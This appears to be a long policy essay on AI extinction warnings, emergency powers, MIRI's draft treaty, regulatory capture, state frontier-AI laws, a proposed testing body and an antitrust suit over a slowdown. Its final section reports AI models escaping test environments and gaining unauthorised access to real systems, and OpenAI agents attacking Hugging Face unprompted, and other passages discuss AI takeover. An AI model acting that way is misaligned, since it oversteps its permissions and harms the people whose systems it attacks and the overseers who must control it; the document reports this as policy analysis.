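Exceptional powers might be worth the danger if they saved lives, but Kemp finds little sign that they do. He cites a review of 20 kinds of response to Covid-19 in which surveillance, police and army interventions, and activating an emergency response ranked among the seven least effective. He also cites a finding that, in natural disasters of similar severity, more people died where constitutions gave the executive more emergency power. In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) think it most plausible that governments use natural disasters as a pretext to gain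 power. They found that basic rights suffered more in countries where declaring an emergency was easier.

These are correlations between countries that differ in many other ways. Floods and epidemics are also a limited guide to a technology that might have to be stopped before it does any harm. Kemp himself supports fast and drastic action, including lockdowns, if governments take it openly and democratically. In *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, Mittiga similarly calls climate change a genuine emergency but wants to involve citizens through climate assemblies instead of leaving the response to an authoritarian government. Contributors to Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, accept transformative emergency measures in rare cases if there are strong checks and balances, clear expiry dates, transparent procedures and the usual constitutional safeguards.

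### Who would hold power under MIRI's draft agreement

Some people who warn of extinction have written down the powers they want. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. A much more detailed one comes from MIRI, the institute that wants governments to halt or strictly control AI development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. (Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task.)

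The agreement would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need permission. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. The agreement would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect.

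| Power | Who would hold it | Check on it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall policy, the budget and the choice of Director-General | An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China | Every member must agree |
| Technical definitions and the list of permitted training methods | A Coalition Technical Body under the Director-General | Any Council member can veto its decisions |
| Urgent changes to the limits on training, chips and research | The Director-General | A change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, and the Council can dismiss the Director-General |
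| Permission for medium-sized training runs | American and Chinese inspectors on site | Either side can refuse, and inspectors may not take data away |

Scher and colleagues propose a ban on research, though they concede that such bans are normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, developers would need 243 times less computation. Inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips and eventually home computers, and Scher and colleagues consider monitoring home computers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Restricting research would shift the scrutiny from ordinary computer owners to researchers. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and propose monitoring them through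 interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) follows up by listing 28 ways to check that researchers comply, but leaves open which research should be illegal. Deciding this would be a considerable power, since it would determine what some scientists may study. Under the draft, the technical body and the Council would hold that power.

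The draft agreement meets the Notice & Comment condition on checks and balances best, because two rival governments would watch each other closely. It is weaker on expiry, because it would last until AI development stopped being catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades, and either founding government could block a proposal to relax the limits. The Council could invite other countries to join its discussions, but not to vote. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow mandates and transparency measures for the powers that each government would gain at home.

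They accept that an authoritarian government could misuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but think the present course is worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence it could control, between one and ten people might hold unrivalled economic and military power. This is a good reply for anyone who expects a company to succeed soon, but anyone who doubts that would see the agreement as creating new powers now to prevent a concentration of power that might never come.

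The agreement would transfer decision-making authority from AI companies to two governments and their technical staff. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. In the terms of the Copenhagen theory, the audience has not accepted the measure.

### Similar words, different institutions

Governments that accept that AI is dangerous may still respond very differently. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares official policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

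Guo and Zhang used software to map which terms appear together within stretches of 15 words. They scored each pair from −1 to 1, where 0 means the two appear together as often as chance would predict. They also measured how many connections each term has and how well connected its neighbours are. They intended the second measure to identify the mechanisms through which officials exercise power.

The EU, the United States and China all write about AI safety and risk, but they link these words to different terms. In the EU texts, "safety" is most closely tied to "health" (0.52), and the best-connected terms concern product certification. In the American texts, "safety" is tied to "robustness" (0.38) and "reliability" (0.34), and the best-connected terms are areas of life such as education, employment and finance. In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both safety and security, is tied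 to "stability" (0.24), and the best-connected terms concern generated content and how to label it. Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU governs AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb the social order.

The American results are based on little text. "Safety" appears only 26 times in that collection, and "finance" only six. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Guo and Zhang also caution that policy texts may differ from what officials do.

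The study starts from the premise that all three governments have securitised AI. Its findings make this doubtful if the word keeps its original meaning of treating something as a threat that justifies exceptional measures, because certifying products and supervising banks are ordinary administration. The findings suggest instead that officials fit a new danger into the institutions they already have. If so, the same warning might lead to more paperwork in Brussels and tighter control of information in Beijing.

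### Trump's response in autumn 2026

President Trump at first rejected the AI warnings of autumn 2026. On 14 September he called fears that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (September 2026). That same month, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. In the theory's terms, the move had failed with the listener who had the most executive power.

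Three weeks later Trump appeared to change course. On 4 October he announced an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...* (October 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, November 2026).

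Putting an intelligence chief in charge of the task force fits the worry about securitisation, because intelligence agencies work largely in secret. Some later scholars argue that an issue can become securitised through routine administration, when security agencies take charge of it without a declared emergency, and the appointment could be the start of that. But a task force does not by itself suspend any law. By late November Trump had accepted that AI needs some management while refusing strict rules, so the full sequence from warning to exceptional power had not taken place. We also can't tell from the dates whether his tone changed because of the warnings, his advisers, new evidence about AI or the approaching midterm elections, any of which may have influenced him.

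Legislators are another audience, and by early December some of them had answered with bills, which is how ordinary politics works.

### The race with China as an emergency claim

Trump's condition about China rests on a second claim of emergency, which people often use against regulation. Officials and executives say that national security or the country's technological lead is under threat because a rival will get ahead unless the country hurries. They use this claim to justify an exceptional measure, lifting or waiving rules that would otherwise apply.

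Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) write in *The Digital Gorilla* that governments are loosening their approach to AI in the name of innovation and geopolitical competition. They quote Vice President Vance, who told the 2025 AI summit in Paris that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that talk of catastrophe adds to demands for exceptional governance, while the executives who warn of catastrophe also ask for huge investment, subsidised energy and looser environmental oversight so that they can build faster than China.

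Luccioni and LaCroix consider the appeal to competition with China strategic, but that competition is real, whether or not it justifies an exemption from environmental rules. Anyone who distrusts warnings of extinction because they might excuse extraordinary powers has the same reason to distrust appeals to competition with China.

Audiences can also reject this claim. Luccioni and LaCroix report that New York State and Thailand have temporarily halted the construction of data centres, and that opposition to them was among the most bipartisan issues in the 2026 midterm elections. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, gives the example of American officials who present Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat. He thinks the officials may not succeed, because European companies have commercial ties with China and good experience with Chinese products.

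### Resilience as an alternative

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out a response to AI that does not depend on emergency powers. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. They recommend reforming institutions and call societal resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

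If they are right about the pace, legislatures and regulators have more time than the talk of emergency suggests. Resilience also spreads power, because the work falls to hospitals, utilities, software companies and local governments. Bostrom himself recommends some such measures, including better monitoring of disease outbreaks, stronger public health services and improved air filtration.

Scher and colleagues reply that resilience may come too slowly. Some weapons, possibly including biological ones, cost little to use and are extremely hard to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may get the new tools first. For example, AI systems could become capable of attacking critical software before engineers have secured all of it. If an AI system permanently took control from humanity, there would be no chance to recover and do better next time.

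This last case is the most difficult for Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, because resilience depends on surviving the first failure. How much weight the case deserves depends on how likely superintelligence is in the near future, and they and MIRI disagree about that. It also supports controlling the development of the most powerful AI systems, not watching whole populations. For cyberattacks and epidemics, the two approaches are easier to combine, and mistakes about the danger would do less harm with resilience. If the threat turned out to be smaller than feared, a country would still have better hospitals and more secure software, whereas an unnecessary surveillance system would remain available to the next government.

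## How safety rules can favour the largest companies

Even without an emergency, a safety law passed after ordinary debate can shift power to large companies if they can easily afford to comply and small companies cannot. Executives who warn about AI and then ask for regulation may benefit from such a law.

### Stigler's theory and Yandle's alliance

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, gave the theory of regulatory capture its classic form. Stigler concluded that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves, and that its design and operation mainly benefit them, in a passage quoted in Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). The usual assumption had been that governments regulate industries to protect the public. In Stigler's account, the state can offer companies subsidies, fixed prices and, above all, protection from new competitors,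 while an organised industry can supply the votes and money that politicians want.

The industry usually has more influence over a rule than the public does because each company has far more at stake than each consumer. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million consumers one dollar a year and brings five companies $20 million each. The companies will hire lobbyists, but the consumers will hardly notice the cost. Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, expects the same in AI. He also cites the argument that agencies lack the expertise to regulate new technologies and so turn to the industry for guidance. He would rather leave AI to general laws on fraud, contracts and injury, which no AI company helped to write.

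Stigler's theory explains some rules much better than others. Capture is a tendency that other forces can overcome. American airlines and trucking companies fought to keep the regulation that protected them, as he would predict, but Congress removed much of it anyway in the late 1970s and in 1980.

Bruce Yandle, another American economist, added a second group to this explanation in 1983. His example was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they think Sunday drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, also benefit, because the laws close their legal competitors for a day. The bootleggers don't have to say anything in public or plan anything with the Baptists, who already give legislators a respectable reason to vote for the laws.

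Andreessen borrowed these terms to attack people who warn about AI, but Yandle's theory doesn't establish whether the Baptists are right. Sunday drinking might do real harm. The theory does show that sincere support for a rule doesn't prevent capture, which weakens one common defence of the AI warnings. It also allows for a case missing from Yandle's example, that of an executive who honestly fears the technology and whose company would profit from the rules. The philosopher Thomas Metcalf applied the theory to AI in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), where he warns that regulation in the name of AI safety is open to capture. If so, legislators should weigh the risk of capture against the harm that a safety rule might prevent.

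### A worked example

The simplest way a rule can favour large companies is by imposing a fixed cost. If obeying a rule costs every company the same amount, F, the burden on a company with annual revenue R is F/R. The figures below are illustrative, with F set at $5 million a year.

| Annual revenue | Burden with no exemption | Burden with an exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 0 |
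| $100 million | 5% | 0 |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Without the exemption, the smallest company's burden is a thousand times heavier than the largest's, and the smallest company would probably close or never open. With the exemption, no company pays more than 1% of its revenue. The company at the threshold still carries twenty times the burden of the largest, but paying 1% of revenue is unlikely to put it out of business. On these figures, an exemption removes most of the risk that the rule will keep small companies out of the market.

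The example leaves out several costs. A company that the law exempts may still want insurance, and an insurer may refuse to cover it without the tests the law requires of larger rivals. Customers can also put pressure on an exempt company to be tested. After the White House planned voluntary government checks on powerful models, PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) suggested that banks and other regulated companies could treat a check as a seal of inspection. A start-up without the seal might lose their business even though no law required one.

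Safety rules can also raise costs for small companies that the rules don't mention, because large developers can pass on some of their duties by contract. Many small companies build their products on a large developer's model. If the law makes the developer responsible for misuse, the developer may require those companies to check their customers' identities or keep records of how people use the product.

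Crossing the threshold also has a cost. A company whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million goes from paying nothing to paying $5 million. If it keeps ten cents of every extra dollar as profit, it needs another $50 million in sales to recover that sum. A company near the threshold might therefore limit its growth, or sell itself to a larger company that already has a compliance department. An exemption meant to protect small companies could then help the largest ones grow.

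### The thresholds in California and New York

Both American states with laws aimed at the most capable models use an exemption of this kind. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. That threshold is a hundred times the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement. A *large* frontier developer must also have had revenue above $500 million, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

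The large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and they face fines of up to $1 million per violation. A smaller company that trains above the computing threshold only has to publish basic facts about a new model and report serious safety incidents to the state. A company below the computing threshold has no duties under these provisions, however high its revenue.

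New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that replaced the spending test with California's revenue threshold of $500 million.

The change to a revenue threshold matters for both competition and safety, because revenue is a good measure of how established a company is but not of how dangerous its models might be. An AI laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing would have met the spending test, yet it falls below the revenue threshold and escapes the heavier duties. It could easily afford them, since a cost of $5 million is only 5% of a $100 million computing budget.

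Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a threshold set at today's frontier will soon cover a much wider range of models, and eventually smaller companies that may be unable to comply. Some thresholds also missed the first "reasoning" models, which were plainly at the frontier but gained much of their ability from training after the main run. SB 53 addresses these problems partly by having a state department review its definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. The $500 million test should keep most start-ups out of the heavier duties even if the computing threshold becomes easy to reach.

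### How different rules affect new companies

An AI law that requires companies to publish a document affects those trying to enter the market very differently from one that requires them to get a licence.

| Rule | What a new company faces | Likely effect on entry |
|---|---|---|
| **Licensing** | It may not train or release a model until officials approve | Potentially the strongest barrier, since officials can refuse |
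| **Pre-release testing** | Fees, and a delay before the model earns anything | Depends on the length of the queue and on who is exempt |
| **Disclosure duties** | Staff time to write and update documents | Usually small |
| **Liability** | Insurance costs beforehand and damages if harm occurs | Nobody needs permission, but one lawsuit could bankrupt a small company |
| **Limits on open-weight models** | Fewer free models to build on | Closes a cheap way into the market |

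The same liability law applies to every company, but it can favour large ones. A company with $10 billion can pay for a mistake that would bankrupt a company with $10 million, so the small company may need to be more cautious or buy expensive insurance. Ball proposes letting developers opt in to inspection by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. Companies that met the standard would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. A start-up that couldn't afford certification would still face such lawsuits, while its large rivals could get protection. Ball wants several certifiers to compete, partly on cost, which might keep certification affordable.

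Limits on open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download and run, raise a different problem. Ball notes that their developers often cannot monitor how people use them, and cannot guarantee that safeguards will stay in place, because a user with the weights can remove the safeguards, frequently with little computing power. If a law required every developer to monitor use, a company selling access through its own servers could comply but an open-weight developer often could not, so the law could drive open models off the market without mentioning them.

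Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing the most capable models would concentrate power. He reasoned that the maker of a model that can do almost anything, like the maker of a computer, can't ensure that nobody will ever misuse it. Requiring that assurance before release would therefore amount to banning the release of the model itself. The company that built it would keep the full version, governments would insist on access, and everybody else would use a restricted product. Those with full access would gain a greater advantage as AI became more powerful. Howard feared that this imbalance could become severe enough to endanger society, and he preferred to regulate harmful uses of AI and leave its development open.

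Howard's argument is stronger if AI will be extremely powerful, so people who expect catastrophe can't dismiss it by pointing to the stakes. They can reply that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. If a model could help a small group make a biological weapon, wide access would help attackers as well as defenders. Howard's case is stronger for software, where many people with the same tools can find and repair flaws. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act goes as far as the proposals he attacked. Both rely mainly on disclosure, and neither requires a licence or prohibits open weights.

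Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, argues that even licensing does not always lead to capture, since plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. This is a fair answer to the claim that capture is inevitable, but an industry can thrive with only a few large companies, so its success doesn't prove that licensing left room for new ones.

### Capture through weak rules

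A weak rule may benefit a company as much as a strict one, and so may a voluntary standard that makes a binding rule seem unnecessary. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that technical measures that companies present as protecting privacy, fairness or safety can also help them avoid or reshape the law. For example, a company might train a model on synthetic data (artificial records that resemble real ones) and then claim that laws on personal data no longer apply. Safety evaluations and benchmarks can draw regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls and away from independent oversight.

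An evaluation may be useful to the public even if it also serves the company, but it is a problem if the same company chooses the test, runs it and decides what to publish. In May 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) made a similar objection to a White House plan for executives and officials to design the vetting of new models together. Hatheway notes that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. A regulator will have trouble finding people who understand frontier models and have never depended on the companies.

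Companies can also use the accusation of capture to escape regulation, which some people call "reverse regulatory capture". A company that wants no safety rules would sound selfish if it said so, but it can present itself as a friend of small business by arguing that the proposed rules would entrench its rivals. This works better when the public distrusts large companies more.

When both sides are equally suspect, their motives give no reason to favour either, so the rule itself has to be judged. Its text is better evidence than their motives because it shows who must comply, who is exempt, what happens to a company that crosses the threshold, and who can change the standard later.

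### The "DMV for AI"

Both accusations featured in a 2026 dispute over an American testing body. The dispute began when the largest companies complained about how the government was treating them. In June, export controls led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models temporarily, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that both companies considered these interventions excessive. The companies therefore had a reason, unrelated to keeping out competitors, to want predictable rules.

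On 14 July, Hassabis proposed a new standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers, with funding from the industry and oversight from the government. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, AI companies would fund the body, and independent technical experts would hold most seats on its board. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. If the tests proved effective, models would have to pass them to enter the American market. The rules would cover every frontier model, open or closed, but exempt start-ups and academic systems.

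The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI welcomed the plan, and Musk called it "a thoughtful framework overall". Amodei agreed that models needed outside testing but wanted a federal agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block unsafe ones. Eastland and Cook reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a government version, which would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

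David Sacks, a venture capitalist, Trump's former AI policy adviser and still co-chair of his technology council, led the opposition. He called the proposed body a "DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle departments where Americans wait for driving licences. According to Freedom Bunker, he predicted that models would queue for testing, the delay would let China win, and the result would be "pure regulatory capture".

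These two objections are in tension. If the queue mainly held back the leading companies, it would hurt the companies that Sacks accused of seeking an advantage. The delay would favour those companies only if it hurt their challengers more. It might, because an established company can rely on income from its existing products for a month while a new one waits to sell its first. Under Hassabis's plan, though, a start-up would be exempt until it built a frontier model. Much would depend on who defined "frontier". Hassabis also told Axios that being tested would be a "prestige kind of asset", and customers might come to expect testing even from exempt companies.

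Kahn reports that Amodei answered the accusation in August by saying that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors. Amodei pointed to exemptions based on revenue or training costs. The California and New York laws include such exemptions, but future rules might not, and a pre-release test would cost more than the disclosure those laws require.

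A draft executive order to create a self-regulatory body circulated and then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In September, the Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out* reported that Trump had decided against an industry-funded regulator on the advice of Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The three feared the regulator would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *黃仁勳、祖克柏聯手擋監管！白宮驚爆AI內鬥* on the Taiwanese site NOWnews, which cited the Wall Street Journal. Musk had praised the plan two months earlier.

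The opponents had interests of their own. Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that compete with those three, and Huang sells chips to the whole industry and would probably sell fewer if development slowed. The Daily Beast noted that Sacks kept financial ties to a venture capital firm with extensive AI holdings. People who speak of reverse capture would expect this pattern, though Zuckerberg might have been right to worry about a standards body that his rivals had helped to design.

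The episode fits the concentration thesis poorly, because access to Trump mattered more than a reputation for understanding the danger. Leaders who had warned about AI got their meetings, and officials drafted something close to their plan, but other rich executives persuaded the president against it.

A voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, replaced the plan. Six companies signed it on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists their commitments as internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by an independent committee of each company's board. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the agreement has no formal means of enforcement, although Trump called it "morally binding". The accord imposes no costs on small companies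 and leaves the signatories to police themselves.

The government's own testers could not have done the job instead. Their centre in the Commerce Department has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and by November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). An industry-funded body would have had more money, but also a stronger reason to please its funders.

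### The antitrust suit over a slowdown

When Amodei called for slower development in September, he also asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between competitors. Antitrust law forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, because customers then lose the benefits of competition. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety.

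David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down without an antitrust exemption. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argued that the two companies together set the frontier and should "stop pretending" that they needed anyone's permission. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was suspicious of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He said they are seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver.

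Ferguson was right to focus on the combination. If the leading companies only slowed down, Cohere and others could catch up with them. A joint slowdown protects the leaders' position only if something also holds back everyone else, such as a licence that newcomers struggle to get. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reported that in August Ferguson had described competition between developers of language models as "pretty ferocious" and said that he worried more about monopolies in chips, power and construction. The need for those inputs already keeps most companies away from the frontier, even without safety rules.

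Current and former antitrust officials doubted that companies needed an exemption to cooperate on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that a 2014 government policy already gives companies some assurance that they can share technical information about cyberattacks. The same reasoning could cover a warning that a certain kind of model had escaped its controls. It is much less clear that it could cover a coordinated slowdown, in which companies would agree on how fast to develop models or when to release them.

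On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of the subscriptions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They rely mainly on public evidence. On 12 September, Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's proposal within a day of one another. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that the complaint also cites a July statement in which senior staff at several AI laboratories said competition was too strong for any company to slow down alone.

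The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself, and that companies may jointly ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They object to private coordination. To win, they will have to show an actual agreement, since rivals do not break the law merely by voicing similar opinions or acting alike. Four executives praising the same essay is weak evidence of a binding deal, though internal messages might be stronger.

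Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, told reporters that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. Like the companies, he warns that AI is dangerous, but he uses the warning to argue that they should not make the decisions about safety.

SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and move the claims against it to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to allow the separation (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling keeps the four companies together as defendants but does not decide whether they had an illegal agreement.

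## What AI companies have argued for and gained

Critics who say large AI companies used fear to win favourable safety laws need evidence that the companies warned officials of danger and that those warnings led to the favourable rules. A law that benefits large companies isn't enough to prove this. Two studies of corporate influence found that companies mostly argued the opposite, that regulation would do harm. Both studies cover the years before September 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development while some of those companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

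### Interviews with policy specialists

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, report 17 anonymous interviews from January and February 2024. The interviewees worked on AI policy in Congress, universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and a philanthropic foundation, some of them in Europe. None worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI models. They most often named these channels of influence:

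| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| **Agenda-setting** | 15 | Steer officials towards some problems and away from others |
| **Advocacy** | 13 | Lobby, hold private meetings and host dinners |
| **Academic capture** | 10 | Fund university research and supply its computing power |
| **Information management** | 9 | Withhold facts about their systems and publicise favourable ones |
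| **Status** | 7 | Benefit from officials' respect for famous executives and engineers |
| **Media capture** | 7 | Influence press coverage |

*Agenda-setting* is influence over which problems policymakers consider, before they decide what to do. Warnings of catastrophe could set the agenda, but most of the arguments interviewees described were against regulation. Companies told officials that rules would make the United States lose its race with China, that safety and innovation conflict, and that freely available models drive economic growth. One interviewee described executives who dismissed outside experts as out of date and claimed that people who build AI aren't afraid of it because they understand it. Those executives were using their epistemic authority to reassure officials, the opposite of what the concentration thesis predicts.

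Most interviewees worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none at all. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies and laws that move duties from a model's developers to the businesses that use it. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and at least two of them doubted this was happening.

One of the doubters, a think-tank executive, said developers weren't yet trying to use regulation to keep out rivals because they had not managed to commercialise their products. That reason no longer holds. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. The other doubter, an economist, thought legal barriers were irrelevant when one training run costs a billion dollars. This argument has become stronger, at least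 for start-ups. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at nearly $900 billion, which few newcomers could match even without regulation.

Most of the interviewees did not think American AI policy had already been captured, though there was little to capture in early 2024, when no regulation of general-purpose AI was in force in the United States, Britain or the EU. Wei and colleagues count an outcome as capture only if industry influence leads to a policy that harms the public interest. Their interviewees named 14 different goals that regulation might serve, and people who disagree about the goals will also disagree about whether capture has occurred.

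The interviews suggest one way a company could gain by asking for regulation. A former congressional staffer said that large companies may want their existing practices written into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to match them. Another interviewee thought that voluntary measures such as Anthropic's safety policy were already setting the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues observe that many companies that support regulation in public support it much less in private, so a public call for rules is weak evidence of what a company's lobbyists ask for.

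### Arguments in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for such tactics in 100 news articles. They took 25 from a collection researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from the months around four events between late 2023 and early 2025: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Two people checked each article for 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and political donations to sponsoring research and disregarding existing laws. They found 249 cases.

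The coders also noted any argument that served to justify the companies' influence, and found at least one in 49 of the articles. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. National interest and competitiveness also ranked high. None of the 11 recurring arguments was a warning of catastrophe. The coders described the arguments in their own words rather than choosing from a list, so they could have recorded such warnings. But they were looking for arguments that justify capture, and may have passed over an executive's warning if they did not think it served that purpose. The 27 mechanisms include playing down risks and overselling what AI can do, but not exaggerating its dangers.

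The counts reflect press coverage more than how often companies use each tactic. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own collection but in only 3% of the Reuters sample. It was probably not that rare, since much lobbying happens in private and reporters write about what they can see. The articles were also difficult to judge. The two coders initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, and they settled the differences by discussion.

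News stories also can't establish what a tactic achieved. A story may report that a company lobbied against a clause and that legislators later removed it, but the legislators might have removed it anyway. Birhane and colleagues make no claim about effects on regulation. Under Wei and colleagues' stricter definition, many of the 249 cases are only attempts at capture, some of which may have failed.

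### The warnings of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In the second week of September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, and that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that this was "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives are more fearful in private than they sound in the press. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*.

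Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought present models posed little risk but feared a superintelligence produced by AI systems that improve themselves. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making such a system safe. His colleague Samuel Marks, also quoted in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), said developers carry on partly because of commercial incentives and partly because they believe less responsible rivals would go ahead without them.

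That weekend Amodei published his call to slow down. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was his alarm at an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

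He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same ongoing access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law hindered this. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

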